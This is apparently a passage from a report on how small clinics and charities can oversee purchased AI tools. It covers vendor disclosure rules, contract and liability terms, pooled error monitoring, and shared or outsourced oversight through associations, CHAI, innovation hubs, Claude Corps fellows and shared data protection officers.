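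| Performance alerts | Ask the vendor to send a test alert, and see who receives it |
| Second model | Put a wrong dose in a practice note |
| Spending limits and approvals | Ask the agent to exceed its limit in a test account |

These tests take perhaps an afternoon, and staff can repeat them after an update. They can reveal a missing or plainly broken default, but they are too small to show that a default works well. A chatbot that correctly declines all 20 questions could still invent an answer to about 15% of such questions. The tests also cannot show how the tool behaves in kinds of cases that nobody thought to try. If a default fails even one test, the organization should assume it must do that part of the oversight itself.

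## Documents, contracts and liability between vendor and user

A small organization that tests an AI tool for an afternoon can find only the faults it thought to test for. For the rest, it depends on what the vendor discloses and, if someone is harmed, on what the vendor has to pay for. A hospital chain can negotiate both, but a charity that signs up online mostly gets what the law requires vendors to give every customer.

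### Instructions for use under Article 13

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. The vendor must state:

- the tool's purpose, and foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- how accurate it was in testing, by what measure, and what could make it less accurate;
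- where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people, and what data the vendor used to train and test it;
- the oversight measures, and how to interpret the output;
- any changes the vendor planned in advance, and the maintenance and updates the tool needs;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

Much of the deployer's work depends on this document. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended articles, shows that deployers must use the vendor's Article 13 information when they describe specific harms in a fundamental rights impact assessment. If the scoring tool's vendor decides that results by language are not "appropriate" to include, the housing charity's assessment will probably lack them too.

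Article 13's requirement that instructions be "comprehensible" should help small organizations, since a charity that can't understand its manual could complain to the market surveillance authority. But Article 13 does not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, along with the other high-risk rules, and it will not cover the advocacy group's chatbot.

### The US rule on source attributes, and its removal

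US clinics have had something similar since January 2025, but they are about to lose it. The HTI-1 rule required developers of certified health record software to disclose 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool the software offered. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health AI blog, lists these attributes, which include who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance. The software also had to give users access to a plain-language description, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

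The certification program is voluntary but reaches most of US healthcare. According to the National Law Review, over 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians' practices use certified software. The two-doctor clinic probably does too. If its triage tool came with the record software, the doctors could look up the attributes. If they bought the tool separately, the rule probably didn't help them.

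ONC, the federal health IT office that also used the name ASTP, proposed removing the requirement in December 2025 and removed it in a final rule, HTI-5, in October 2026. The removal takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Developers also no longer have to apply risk management to these tools. Pennic (2026) notes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that this ends certification audits of how developers monitor drift. A clinic whose software still displays the attributes should save a copy of them now.

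Nonalgorithmic summarizes ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the descriptions, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The last reason is weak for a small clinic because the nondiscrimination rule, Section 1557, binds the clinic and not the vendor. The two doctors must still make reasonable efforts to find out whether a tool uses race, sex or age, but their vendor no longer has to tell them.

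ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), also argues that lower barriers will increase competition and give providers more choice. That may be true, but more choice is less useful to a buyer who can't tell the products apart.

In February 2026, NACHC, the health centers' association, urged the government to keep the requirement. Its letter gives the example of a tool that selects high-risk patients for extra care but rarely selects anyone from a low-income zip code, because the vendor trained it on insurance claims from wealthier patients. Without the vendor's description, a health center might notice the pattern but would not know the cause. The letter also puts the price of an independent security test at $20,000 to $80,000. Testing an algorithm for bias is different work, but the figure gives some idea of the cost of hiring an expert to find out what a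 vendor won't disclose.

### Whether a lay reader can use these documents

When ONC proposed the removal, it argued that most clinical users lack the time or technical background for source attributes, and that no public evidence showed any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever looked at one. In a letter opposing the change, California Department of Justice (2026) quotes both claims and replies that healthcare providers it spoke to wanted understandable information from vendors. It also cites a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents called AI transparency important.

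Neither side has good evidence. Vendors have little reason to publish how often customers open these descriptions, often called model cards, so a lack of public evidence doesn't show that nobody reads them. The survey's respondents belong to a coalition that promotes model cards, and people can want a document they can't understand.

Nonalgorithmic makes a better argument, which is that the main readers were always the people who buy and approve tools, not nurses on a night shift. Those people sit on a committee at a large hospital, but at the clinic one of the doctors would read the document once before signing the contract, and perhaps again after an update.

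Direct tests of these documents on non-technical readers are hard to find. The closest is a surveillance experiment by Bowers and colleagues, who recommended combining documents with practice. Judging from their contents, however, lay readers could use some of the information. A doctor needs no technical expertise to understand that a vendor tested a tool only on adults, that it isn't meant for psychiatric patients, or that a drug company paid for it. These are often the most useful facts in the document because they can rule out a tool altogether.

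Accuracy figures are harder to use. Suppose the triage tool's manual gives a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that the tool marks 90% of urgent messages as urgent, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it marks 95% of routine messages as routine. If 30 of the clinic's 1,000 monthly messages are urgent, the tool will catch 27 and miss three, and it will also mark about 49 routine messages as urgent. Nearly two thirds of its "urgent" labels will be wrong, despite the high figures in the manual.

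The vendor could print those counts in the manual, and any nurse would understand them. A buyer can also ask, "Out of 1,000 messages like ours, how many will the tool get wrong, and in which direction?" A vendor that can't answer has probably not tested the tool on similar messages.

Buyers can't assume that a bigger organization has already questioned the vendor. The California Department of Justice began an inquiry into healthcare algorithms in 2022, and many of the hospitals it contacted said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the vendor had built the tool. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

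### Contract terms for a small buyer

A contract can require disclosure where no law does. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update. The clinic has much less bargaining power, but it would be asking for a document that its vendor has already written and could send with almost no effort.

The best-known templates come from the EU. In March 2025, a community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others. They cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and audits, and oblige the supplier to help explain how the system works. The clauses are voluntary and leave payment and liability to the main contract. They are meant for public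 authorities, which can require suppliers to accept them as a condition of bidding. A charity can't do that, but it can use the light version as a checklist.

According to the text on Eduverse, the AI Act also lets the AI Office recommend model contract terms between the vendor of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components. These terms could help the charity indirectly if its vendor gets better information about the underlying AI model as a result.

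Five terms matter most for oversight. The last column describes the typical click-through agreement, which the buyer accepts by ticking a box.

| Term | What to ask for | Typical click-through agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Thirty days' notice, in plain language, of any update that changes what the tool does | The vendor may change the service at any time |
| Access to logs | A download of all outputs and overrides | Whatever the screen shows, for as long as the vendor keeps it |
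| Results by group | Error rates by language, age and disability | No such duty |
| Help with incidents | A named contact, a reply within a day and a written explanation | General support, with no duty to explain |
| Exit | The right to leave at once after a serious fault, with all records in a usable format | Cancellation at the end of the billing period and a short time to export data |

Under click-through agreements, buyers usually get no advance notice, no results broken down by group and no real help with incidents. They usually get only partial access to logs, and leaving is slow. The vendor also tends to supply the tool "as is", make the customer responsible for checking its output, and cap its own liability at the past year's fees. For a charity that pays €200 a month, the cap would be €2,400.

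A small buyer that can get only one of these terms should probably choose notice of changes. NEDA lost control of its chatbot after an update that its vendor considered part of the contract. Notice also takes a vendor little effort, since the vendor has to know what it changed.

The charity is legally required to keep only the logs it controls, so an agreement that leaves those logs with the vendor reduces its duty. But if a rejected family complains, the charity will have no record of its own to show how the tool scored them. It can partly solve this by saving the ranked list every week.

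Customers in the EU can leave a vendor more easily than they would expect from reading a typical agreement. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of many online services a right to switch providers and take their data with them.

A charity that can't change the contract can still email the five requests to two or three vendors before it buys, and choose partly by their answers. Many agreements include a clause that replaces all earlier promises, so a promise in a salesperson's email may not be binding. A one-page addendum signed by the vendor is much safer. Paying monthly also gives the charity some leverage, which it would lose by signing for three years to get a discount.

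The charity should also ask how the vendor makes its money. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors review requests for treatment and earn part of what Medicare saves on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This doesn't prove that the payments lowered the AI's approval rate, since a tool designed to leave doubtful cases to people could also produce this gap. But it is a good reason to find out about such payments before trusting a vendor's settings.

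### How much a vendor's promise to pay is worth

A small buyer that can't inspect a tool can still see whether the vendor is willing to pay when the tool fails. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models this kind of commitment mathematically. It concerns sellers of expert services who promise that a capable human stands behind their AI, but its basic conditions also apply to tool vendors. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a stake in the subject.

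Suppose a failure costs the customer *v*, and the customer can prove the vendor's fault in a share *θ* of cases. A promised payment *L* works only if it meets three conditions:

- *L* is at least *v* ÷ *θ*, so that the payments make up for the cases the customer can't prove.
- *L* is no more than the vendor can actually pay.
- *L* is no more than *m* × *v*, where *m* is the largest multiple of the actual loss that a court will enforce.

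If a faulty update costs the charity €10,000 and the charity can prove this half the time, the vendor would have to promise €20,000 for the charity to break even on average. If a court awards only actual losses, the payment would fall to €10,000 and the charity would recover €5,000 on average. The click-through cap of €2,400 would reduce that average to €1,200.

The charity's ability to prove fault depends heavily on its logs and on notice of updates, so contract terms that secure both also make any promise of payment more valuable. The vendor may need insurance to pay. Bauer notes that exclusions for generative AI entered insurance policies in January 2026, which could leave a start-up with only its own money to pay claims.

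### The revised Product Liability Directive

Some liability exists whatever the contract says. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI that runs online, as a product. People who are harmed must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

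Proving a defect in an AI system would normally take an expert, so the directive makes proof easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. It can also presume a defect or a causal link in some situations, including when the product is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce, and it can't exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

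However, the directive covers only certain kinds of harm. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. They can also claim for damaged property, unless they use it only for work, and for lost or corrupted data, unless they use it for work at all. According to a recital, economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Only individuals can claim for harm they suffer, so a charity or clinic can't use the directive to recover its own losses.

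The directive therefore protects the clinic's patients much better than the other organizations' clients. If a defect makes the triage tool mark a heart attack as routine, the patient can claim against the vendor. The nurse's failure to catch the error does not reduce what the vendor owes the patient, though national law may let the vendor recover part of it from the clinic. A family that the scoring tool ranks too low loses a chance of a home, which is not among the harms the directive lists. A visitor who misses a hearing because of the chatbot's answer has probably not suffered a listed harm either.

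The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue vendors and deployers for harm caused by careless design or use of AI, which might have filled part of this gap. The European Commission dropped the proposal from its work program in February 2025, and Bauer notes that it has no successor.

The proposal might not have helped the family much anyway. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that it excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to describe their products as having a "human in the loop". The housing charity's caseworkers make the final decisions, so the proposal might well not have covered its applicants.

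The family can still bring a claim under national law on discrimination or negligence. The charity is the obvious defendant, since it made the decision and the family has no contract with the vendor. If the charity loses, it can try to recover the money from the vendor, but under the click-through agreement it may get no more than €2,400.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a similar problem for individuals in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can likewise absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

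One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion concentrated on the pilots' errors, which were serious. But automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and control returned to them just when they had no reliable airspeed readings.

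Suppose an update makes the housing charity's scoring tool misread the dates in one common type of eviction letter. A family with five days left gets a low score. The caseworkers start at the top of the list, so nobody opens the family's file, and the family loses its home. The charity's AI policy names one caseworker as the overseer, and a local newspaper reporter asks why that caseworker didn't catch the mistake.

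Elish's description fits this caseworker well. They could override the score of any file they opened, but did not know about the update, had no figures on how the tool handled such letters, and had two hours a week for oversight. The vendor's manual may also state that a qualified person must review every score. That sentence would shift the blame to the customer at no expense to the vendor, even though the charity bought the tool so that its staff would not have to read every file first.

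The caseworker might have accepted the score even with the file open. In an experiment Bauer cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. When trained people make an error this predictably, punishing one of them is unlikely to prevent it from happening again.

The obvious objection to vendor liability is that deployers choose the tool and decide how to use it. Air France's pilots did not design their working conditions, but the charity decided to buy a scoring tool, rank families with it and read only the files at the top. The eviction letter was in the file, where staff could have read it. If the vendor had to pay for every bad decision its customers made with a score, customers would have little reason to be careful.

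This defends the vendor well against the charity but poorly against the caseworker, who made none of those choices. The defense is also weaker when the charity could not have made an informed choice, because the vendor hid the update or the AI was added to software the charity already had. It is fairer to ask who could have prevented each part of the failure.

| What went wrong | Who had the most control over it |
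|---|---|
| The update made the tool misread dates | The vendor |
| Customers did not hear about the update | The vendor |
| Staff never read low-ranked files | The director |
| The overseer had two hours a week | The director and the board |
| The overseer read the letter and left the score unchanged (if this had happened) | The overseer |

In this case, the caseworker is responsible for none of it. The charity can make that clear when it appoints an overseer by writing a short note that states what the overseer can see and change, how many hours they have, and who decides everything else. If the overseer reports that two hours are not enough and the director does nothing, the note will show whose decision that was.

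The note doesn't help the family, who can recover only what the charity can pay. The director should therefore ask the charity's insurer, in writing, whether its policy covers decisions staff make with an AI tool.

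## Sharing or outsourcing oversight

A clinic or charity can get much of the technical expertise it lacks from outside. An outside expert can compare vendors' test results or work out whether an error rate has risen, and can do this once for many organizations that use the same tool. But the expert lacks the staff's firsthand knowledge of individual cases, such as whether a patient sounded short of breath on the phone.

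| Job | What outsiders can do | What has to stay inside |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Examine the vendors' evidence and test the shortlisted tools | Decide whether to use AI for this work at all |
| Checking | Show staff where the tool tends to fail | Read the message or file before the output takes effect |
| Monitoring | Design the sample, combine the counts and run the statistics | Judge which outputs were wrong |
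| Stopping | Warn that the tool has failed elsewhere | Switch it off and do the work another way |
| Reporting | Combine reports from many users and press the vendor for a fix | Notice the fault and tell the people it affected |

The work in the last column takes mostly domain knowledge and authority, which small organizations tend to have. A charity in the EU also keeps legal responsibility even if it appoints an outside overseer, and someone who visits once a month can't correct a score between visits.

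### An association that serves its members

The Iowa Primary Care Association provides training and shared services to 14 community health centers. The association's staff describe how they help the centers with AI in CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026), an interview by the Coalition for Health AI. The association's director of technology, Kari Pape Rosentrater, works with the IT leaders of all 14 centers on cybersecurity, policies and the evaluation of AI tools. She says the centers' teams did not know what questions to ask at first. The association used the coalition's risk and evaluation frameworks to write playbooks that each center can adapt. The playbooks don't prescribe roles, because one person in a smaller center may hold several.

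The association wants to try tools on a small scale and then spread the ones that work. For example, one center is piloting a tool that reschedules appointments inside the record system, and other centers are watching closely. Federal money pays for part of this work.

The staff describe help with choosing and introducing tools but do not mention counting errors afterwards. Their evidence of results is early and anecdotal. Clinicians in small pilots of note-taking software report less work after hours, but these reports do not measure how often the notes are wrong.

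This model can fail because members don't have to wait for the association. Rosentrater says many centers are already adopting note-takers on their own. Her time is also limited, since a full-time director who split a 40-hour week equally among 14 centers would have less than three hours for each, including time for cybersecurity. A bad recommendation could also reach all 14 centers at once.

The Massachusetts League of Community Health Centers has a similar program, also federally funded. Its *Shaping AI, Together* describes a playbook, a list of vetted vendors and a plan to use the centers' combined purchasing power to influence what the industry builds. Joint purchasing could win contract terms that no single clinic would get, such as advance notice of updates. But the league describes the listed vendors as already in use at several centers and offering low costs, pilot programs or a promised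 return on investment. None of these measures accuracy, so a clinic should ask what the vetting involved.

### Pooling checked cases

An association could also pool cases from members that check too few on their own. A clinic that checks 20 cases a month takes about eight months to reach the 150 needed to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 10%. Fourteen such clinics together check 280 a month, so they reach 150 in about 16 days.

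| What the clinics want to detect | Cases needed | One clinic | 14 clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors rise from 5% to 10% | 150 | 7½ months | 16 days |
| Errors rise from 5% to 7% | 820 | nearly 3½ years | 3 months |
| Errors rise from 5% to 10% for the tenth of patients who write in Spanish | 1,500, to include 150 in Spanish | over 6 years | just over 5 months |
| The share of missed cases rises from 5% to 10% for a condition that 2% of patients have | 7,500, to include 150 with the condition | over 31 years | 2¼ years |

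The clinics could instead use the pool to save time. If each checked only 11 messages a month, they would still have 154 between them. They wouldn't need to share any patient's words. For each message, a clinic could send just the tool's label, the correct label, the language and the software version.

The association should not run a new test on every batch of 150, though. That would mean about 22 tests a year, and if each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 68% chance of at least one in a year when nothing had changed. Testing 840 cases every quarter would cut that chance to about 19% and could also detect the smaller rise to 7%. But a bad update might go unnoticed for up to three months, so each clinic would still have to watch for obvious failures.

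#### What the calculation assumes

Pooling error data works only if the clinics use the same tool. Two triage tools from different vendors can fail in different ways, so their average error rate doesn't describe either tool.

The clinics also need to use the same version of the tool, with the same settings. If the vendor updates the tool at seven of the 14 clinics and the update doubles the error rate there to 10%, the pooled rate rises only to 7.5%. Detecting that increase takes about 540 cases, or nearly two months. If the association records each clinic's version and tests the seven updated clinics separately, it can detect the change in about a month.

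Clinics that pool their error counts should have similar patients, or at least the mix of clinics should stay the same. If the error rate is normally 3% at half the clinics and 7% at the other half, the average is 5%. In a month when only the clinics with the higher rate send in their counts, the average rises to 7% even though the tool hasn't changed.

Finally, the reviewers have to agree on what counts as an error. One nurse may think a message about a rash can wait until Monday, while another would answer it the same day. The association could give every reviewer the same ten messages once a year and discuss the ones they label differently.

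#### What the pool hides about one clinic

Suppose the tool's error rate rises to 20% at one clinic, perhaps because many of its patients write in Portuguese, and stays at 5% at the other 13. The pooled rate is then about 6%. A batch of 150 cases has only about a one-in-five chance of containing the 12 errors that would set off the alarm.

The association therefore has to look at each clinic's figures as well. It could call any clinic that finds four or more errors in its 20 cases. This rule would flag the faulty clinic in about 59% of months and at least one of the others by chance in about 19% of months. A false alarm creates little work if the clinic responds by checking another 20 messages.

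There is little direct evidence on how well independent clinics can run such a pool. US hospitals that belong to a system test their AI much more often than independent ones. That is encouraging, but a hospital system can order its members to take part, while an association has to persuade a busy nurse to send in the counts every month.

### Standards bodies and testing laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a nonprofit whose members include hospitals, health centers and technology companies. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of assurance laboratories to test AI tools independently before hospitals and clinics used them. The network would have relieved small clinics of testing, the part of choosing a tool that they find hardest.

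Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, had promoted a network of roughly 30 laboratories to test AI tools. In October 2024, members were still asking who would pay for the tests and how providers with few resources would get the results. The plan collapsed a few months later. Anderson now calls it a misstep because clinicians were more interested in monitoring tools after deployment than in testing them before purchase. He also recalled that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

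That hospital's experience shows how expensive full oversight can be, but it may be a poor guide to what small providers need. Unlike a hospital with its own analysts, a two-doctor clinic can't test a tool before buying it.

CHAI turned to vetting companies that sell software for managing and monitoring AI. One service did resemble the original plan, though. BeeKeeperAI tests heart failure models on patient data from two medical schools. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, the service tests how well a model performs on nationally representative data but can't validate the model locally. The clinic would still have to find out whether the model works for its own patients.

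CHAI's independence is also hard to judge. Founding health systems pledged $1.25 million, and one start-up told Fierce Healthcare that some start-ups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. The terms are not public, so a clinic can't tell whether CHAI earns more when a company it recommends makes a sale. In 2025, the federal health department's deputy secretary attacked CHAI for a different reason, calling it a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Anderson replied that CHAI is neither a regulator nor a gatekeeper.

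#### Guidance and certification

CHAI's most useful products for small clinics are probably its free documents. In 2025 it published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. The guidance recommends that every healthcare organization designate someone with "appropriate technology expertise, ideally in AI if available", to lead its use of AI. The two-doctor clinic has nobody like that. But the guidance allows an outside company or the vendor to do the monitoring, and it recommends checking tools more often the closer they are to decisions about patients.

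The guidance also encourages organizations to send reports of AI faults, with names removed, to an independent body that can look for patterns. One option is a Patient Safety Organization, a type of body that the US government lists to collect confidential reports of medical errors. If nine clinics report the same strange label from a triage tool, the body can tell whether it was a fluke, which no clinic could tell from its own single case.

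In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification to go with the guidance. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the certification covers how a hospital or health system manages AI but doesn't validate individual tools. It therefore can't help the clinic choose a note-taker. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health network, was the first organization to earn it.

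The Joint Commission tried to make the certification suitable for small providers. Its chief information officer, William Walders, told Healthcare Dive that it had considered prescribing who should sit on an AI committee. It dropped the idea because at some small hospitals the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler. This flexibility makes the certification easier to earn, but it may also make it a weaker sign that someone at the provider can tell when a tool is failing.

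CHAI also offers small centers free worksheets and a questionnaire for vendors. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for New York health centers, advises them to explore sharing services with their peers. The slides include a risk-rating tool that a doctor could use without technical expertise. On one of its factors, an AI tool counts as low-risk if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it. That seems too lenient, given how often nurses and doctors accepted wrong outputs in experiments.

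In August 2025, CHAI and NACHC, the national association of health centers, announced a partnership to produce a curriculum, research and a certification for vendors that sell to these centers, according to Healthcare Dive. Vendor certification could greatly help a clinic with no analyst, but only if it includes tests of accuracy on patients like the clinic's own. Such evidence is still scarce. *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, December 2026) reported Anderson's view that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that the tools work.

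### Public advice centers

In Europe, public money pays for some of this help. The EU and national governments fund European Digital Innovation Hubs, which advise smaller companies and public bodies on technology. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the hubs' services as testing before investing, digital training, networking and advice on finance. Germany also has about 100 AI instructors who give small and medium-sized businesses impartial advice, workshops and AI readiness checks.

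These services mainly cover choosing a tool and training staff. Testing before investing is especially valuable because it lets a small organization try a tool with an expert who doesn't work for the vendor. But if an update makes the tool worse months later, the hub won't be involved unless the organization asks for help again.

Capacity is also limited. Germany has more than three million small and medium-sized businesses, and if they all asked for help, each instructor would have about three minutes a year for each business. A donation-funded advocacy group may not qualify, because it may not count as a business either for these services or under the AI Act, so it should ask its nearest hub before relying on the hub's help. The regulator's guide describes what the services offer but gives no figures on whether organizations that use them oversee AI any better.

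### Staff and grants from AI companies

Some AI companies now pay for the technical help that nonprofits can't afford. The largest program is Claude Corps, from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in at least 400 US nonprofits for one year each, at a salary of $85,000. Each host also gets a $10,000 grant and up to $2,500 in Claude licenses and credits per fellow.

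For the housing charity, a full-time employee who understands AI would be a major change. Fellows learn to run an AI evaluation before they arrive, so one could set up the comparison of scores by language, write the test questions or build a simple log of errors. In principle, a fellow could help with all five jobs.

The program's purpose is to help nonprofits use Claude, though, and oversight is at most part of that. Anthropic's *Program overview* suggests projects such as a triage tool for case managers and an intake screener for a legal aid clinic. The host owns whatever the fellow builds and must maintain it after the fellow leaves. A charity could start the year with one AI tool and end it with three, and have no outside vendor to call when either of the new ones fails. Fellows also have less than two years of full-time work experience, and the host supervises them. A director who can't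 judge a fellow's evaluation of a tool may accept it without question.

#### The conflict of interest

A host organization must already be a Claude customer. The Next Web, a technology news site, points out that fellows train on Claude and that nonprofits will be left with systems tied to Anthropic's products. This matters most when an organization is choosing a tool or deciding whether to stop using one. A good adviser sometimes has to recommend a competitor's tool, or none at all, which is harder to do when the vendor pays the adviser's salary.

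Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, objects more broadly that "the fox can't guard the henhouse" (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*). She argues that the public, not AI companies, should decide how to regulate those companies and what they owe society. She also wants governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms.

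Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Gamboa that the company runs its research and business teams separately and is open about the bad things its research finds. Michael Ellison, who runs CodePath, the nonprofit that employs the fellows, says organizations serving most Americans need people who will meet them where they are. Jennifer Blatz, whose nonprofit StriveTogether is hosting two fellows, says AI is "a tool – not the whole strategy". The program also has some protections, since the host chooses the projects and a separate nonprofit, Social Finance, leads the evaluation.

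These answers show why a nonprofit might reasonably accept a fellow, but they don't remove the conflict. Most small nonprofits would have no technical help without a fellow, and a biased expert can still find a broken tool. The director could ask the fellow to write down, in the first month, how to switch off each tool and move the work to another vendor. The nonprofit should get advice from someone else on whether to keep Claude.

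There are no results yet. The first 100 or so fellows were due to start on October 19, 2026. Anthropic says it will rigorously measure how far hosts have advanced their missions, which is different from measuring how many of a tool's errors the hosts catch.

OpenAI's foundation gives money instead of staff. It announced a new $50 million commitment in June 2026, according to Varela's *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence*. A grant can be better for oversight than a fellow if its terms let the charity hire an independent analyst. However, the foundation holds equity in OpenAI, so it has more to give when the company does well. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Critics see a conflict of interest, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached oversight conditions when they approved the company's restructuring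 in 2025.

### The shared data protection officer

European privacy law already allows organizations to share experts. Since 2018 the GDPR has required public bodies, and organizations whose main work involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer must have expert knowledge but doesn't have to be an employee, and several public bodies may share one. Municipalities in Iceland can share an officer if each has easy access to that person, according to *Joint or external data protection officer*, a page on the country's public services website, Ísland.is.

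The law divides the work in a way that would also suit AI oversight. The officer advises, monitors compliance and deals with the regulator, while the organization makes the decisions and remains responsible for them. The organization may not tell the officer what conclusions to reach or assign other duties that conflict with the role. A vendor's employee could hardly oversee the vendor's own tool without such a conflict.

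The arrangement has worked moderately well. In 2023, 25 national regulators investigated the position of these officers, and the EDPB, the board that coordinates the regulators, described the investigation in *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Most officers said they had the skills they needed, received training and could act independently, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). These are the officers' own opinions, and officers who lack the skills they need may not know it.

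The main weakness is the officer's limited time for each client. IAPP quotes the board's warning that external officers "may end up spreading themselves too thinly" across clients. Portolano Cavallo's *The role of the DPO in the public sector* reports that Italy's regulator has raised a similar concern about small municipalities that share one officer. An officer who works 1,600 hours a year for 40 clients has 40 hours for each, which is less than an hour a week.

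Expert advice also doesn't ensure that an organization acts on it. Sweden's data protection regulator, IMY, found in *Data protection in practice* (2023) that fewer than half of data protection officers thought their organization worked continually and systematically on data protection. Many also lacked time. The survey covered officers in general, not only those shared between organizations, so outsiders' distance from the organization isn't the only problem.

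A group of charities that hires a shared AI expert should put a minimum number of hours for each member in the contract and name a deputy to cover holidays. Each charity also needs one employee who receives the expert's advice and has the authority to act on it the same day. If the expert emails on Friday that an update has broken the scoring tool, and the only person who reads those emails is away until Monday, caseworkers will spend Friday offering homes from a faulty list.
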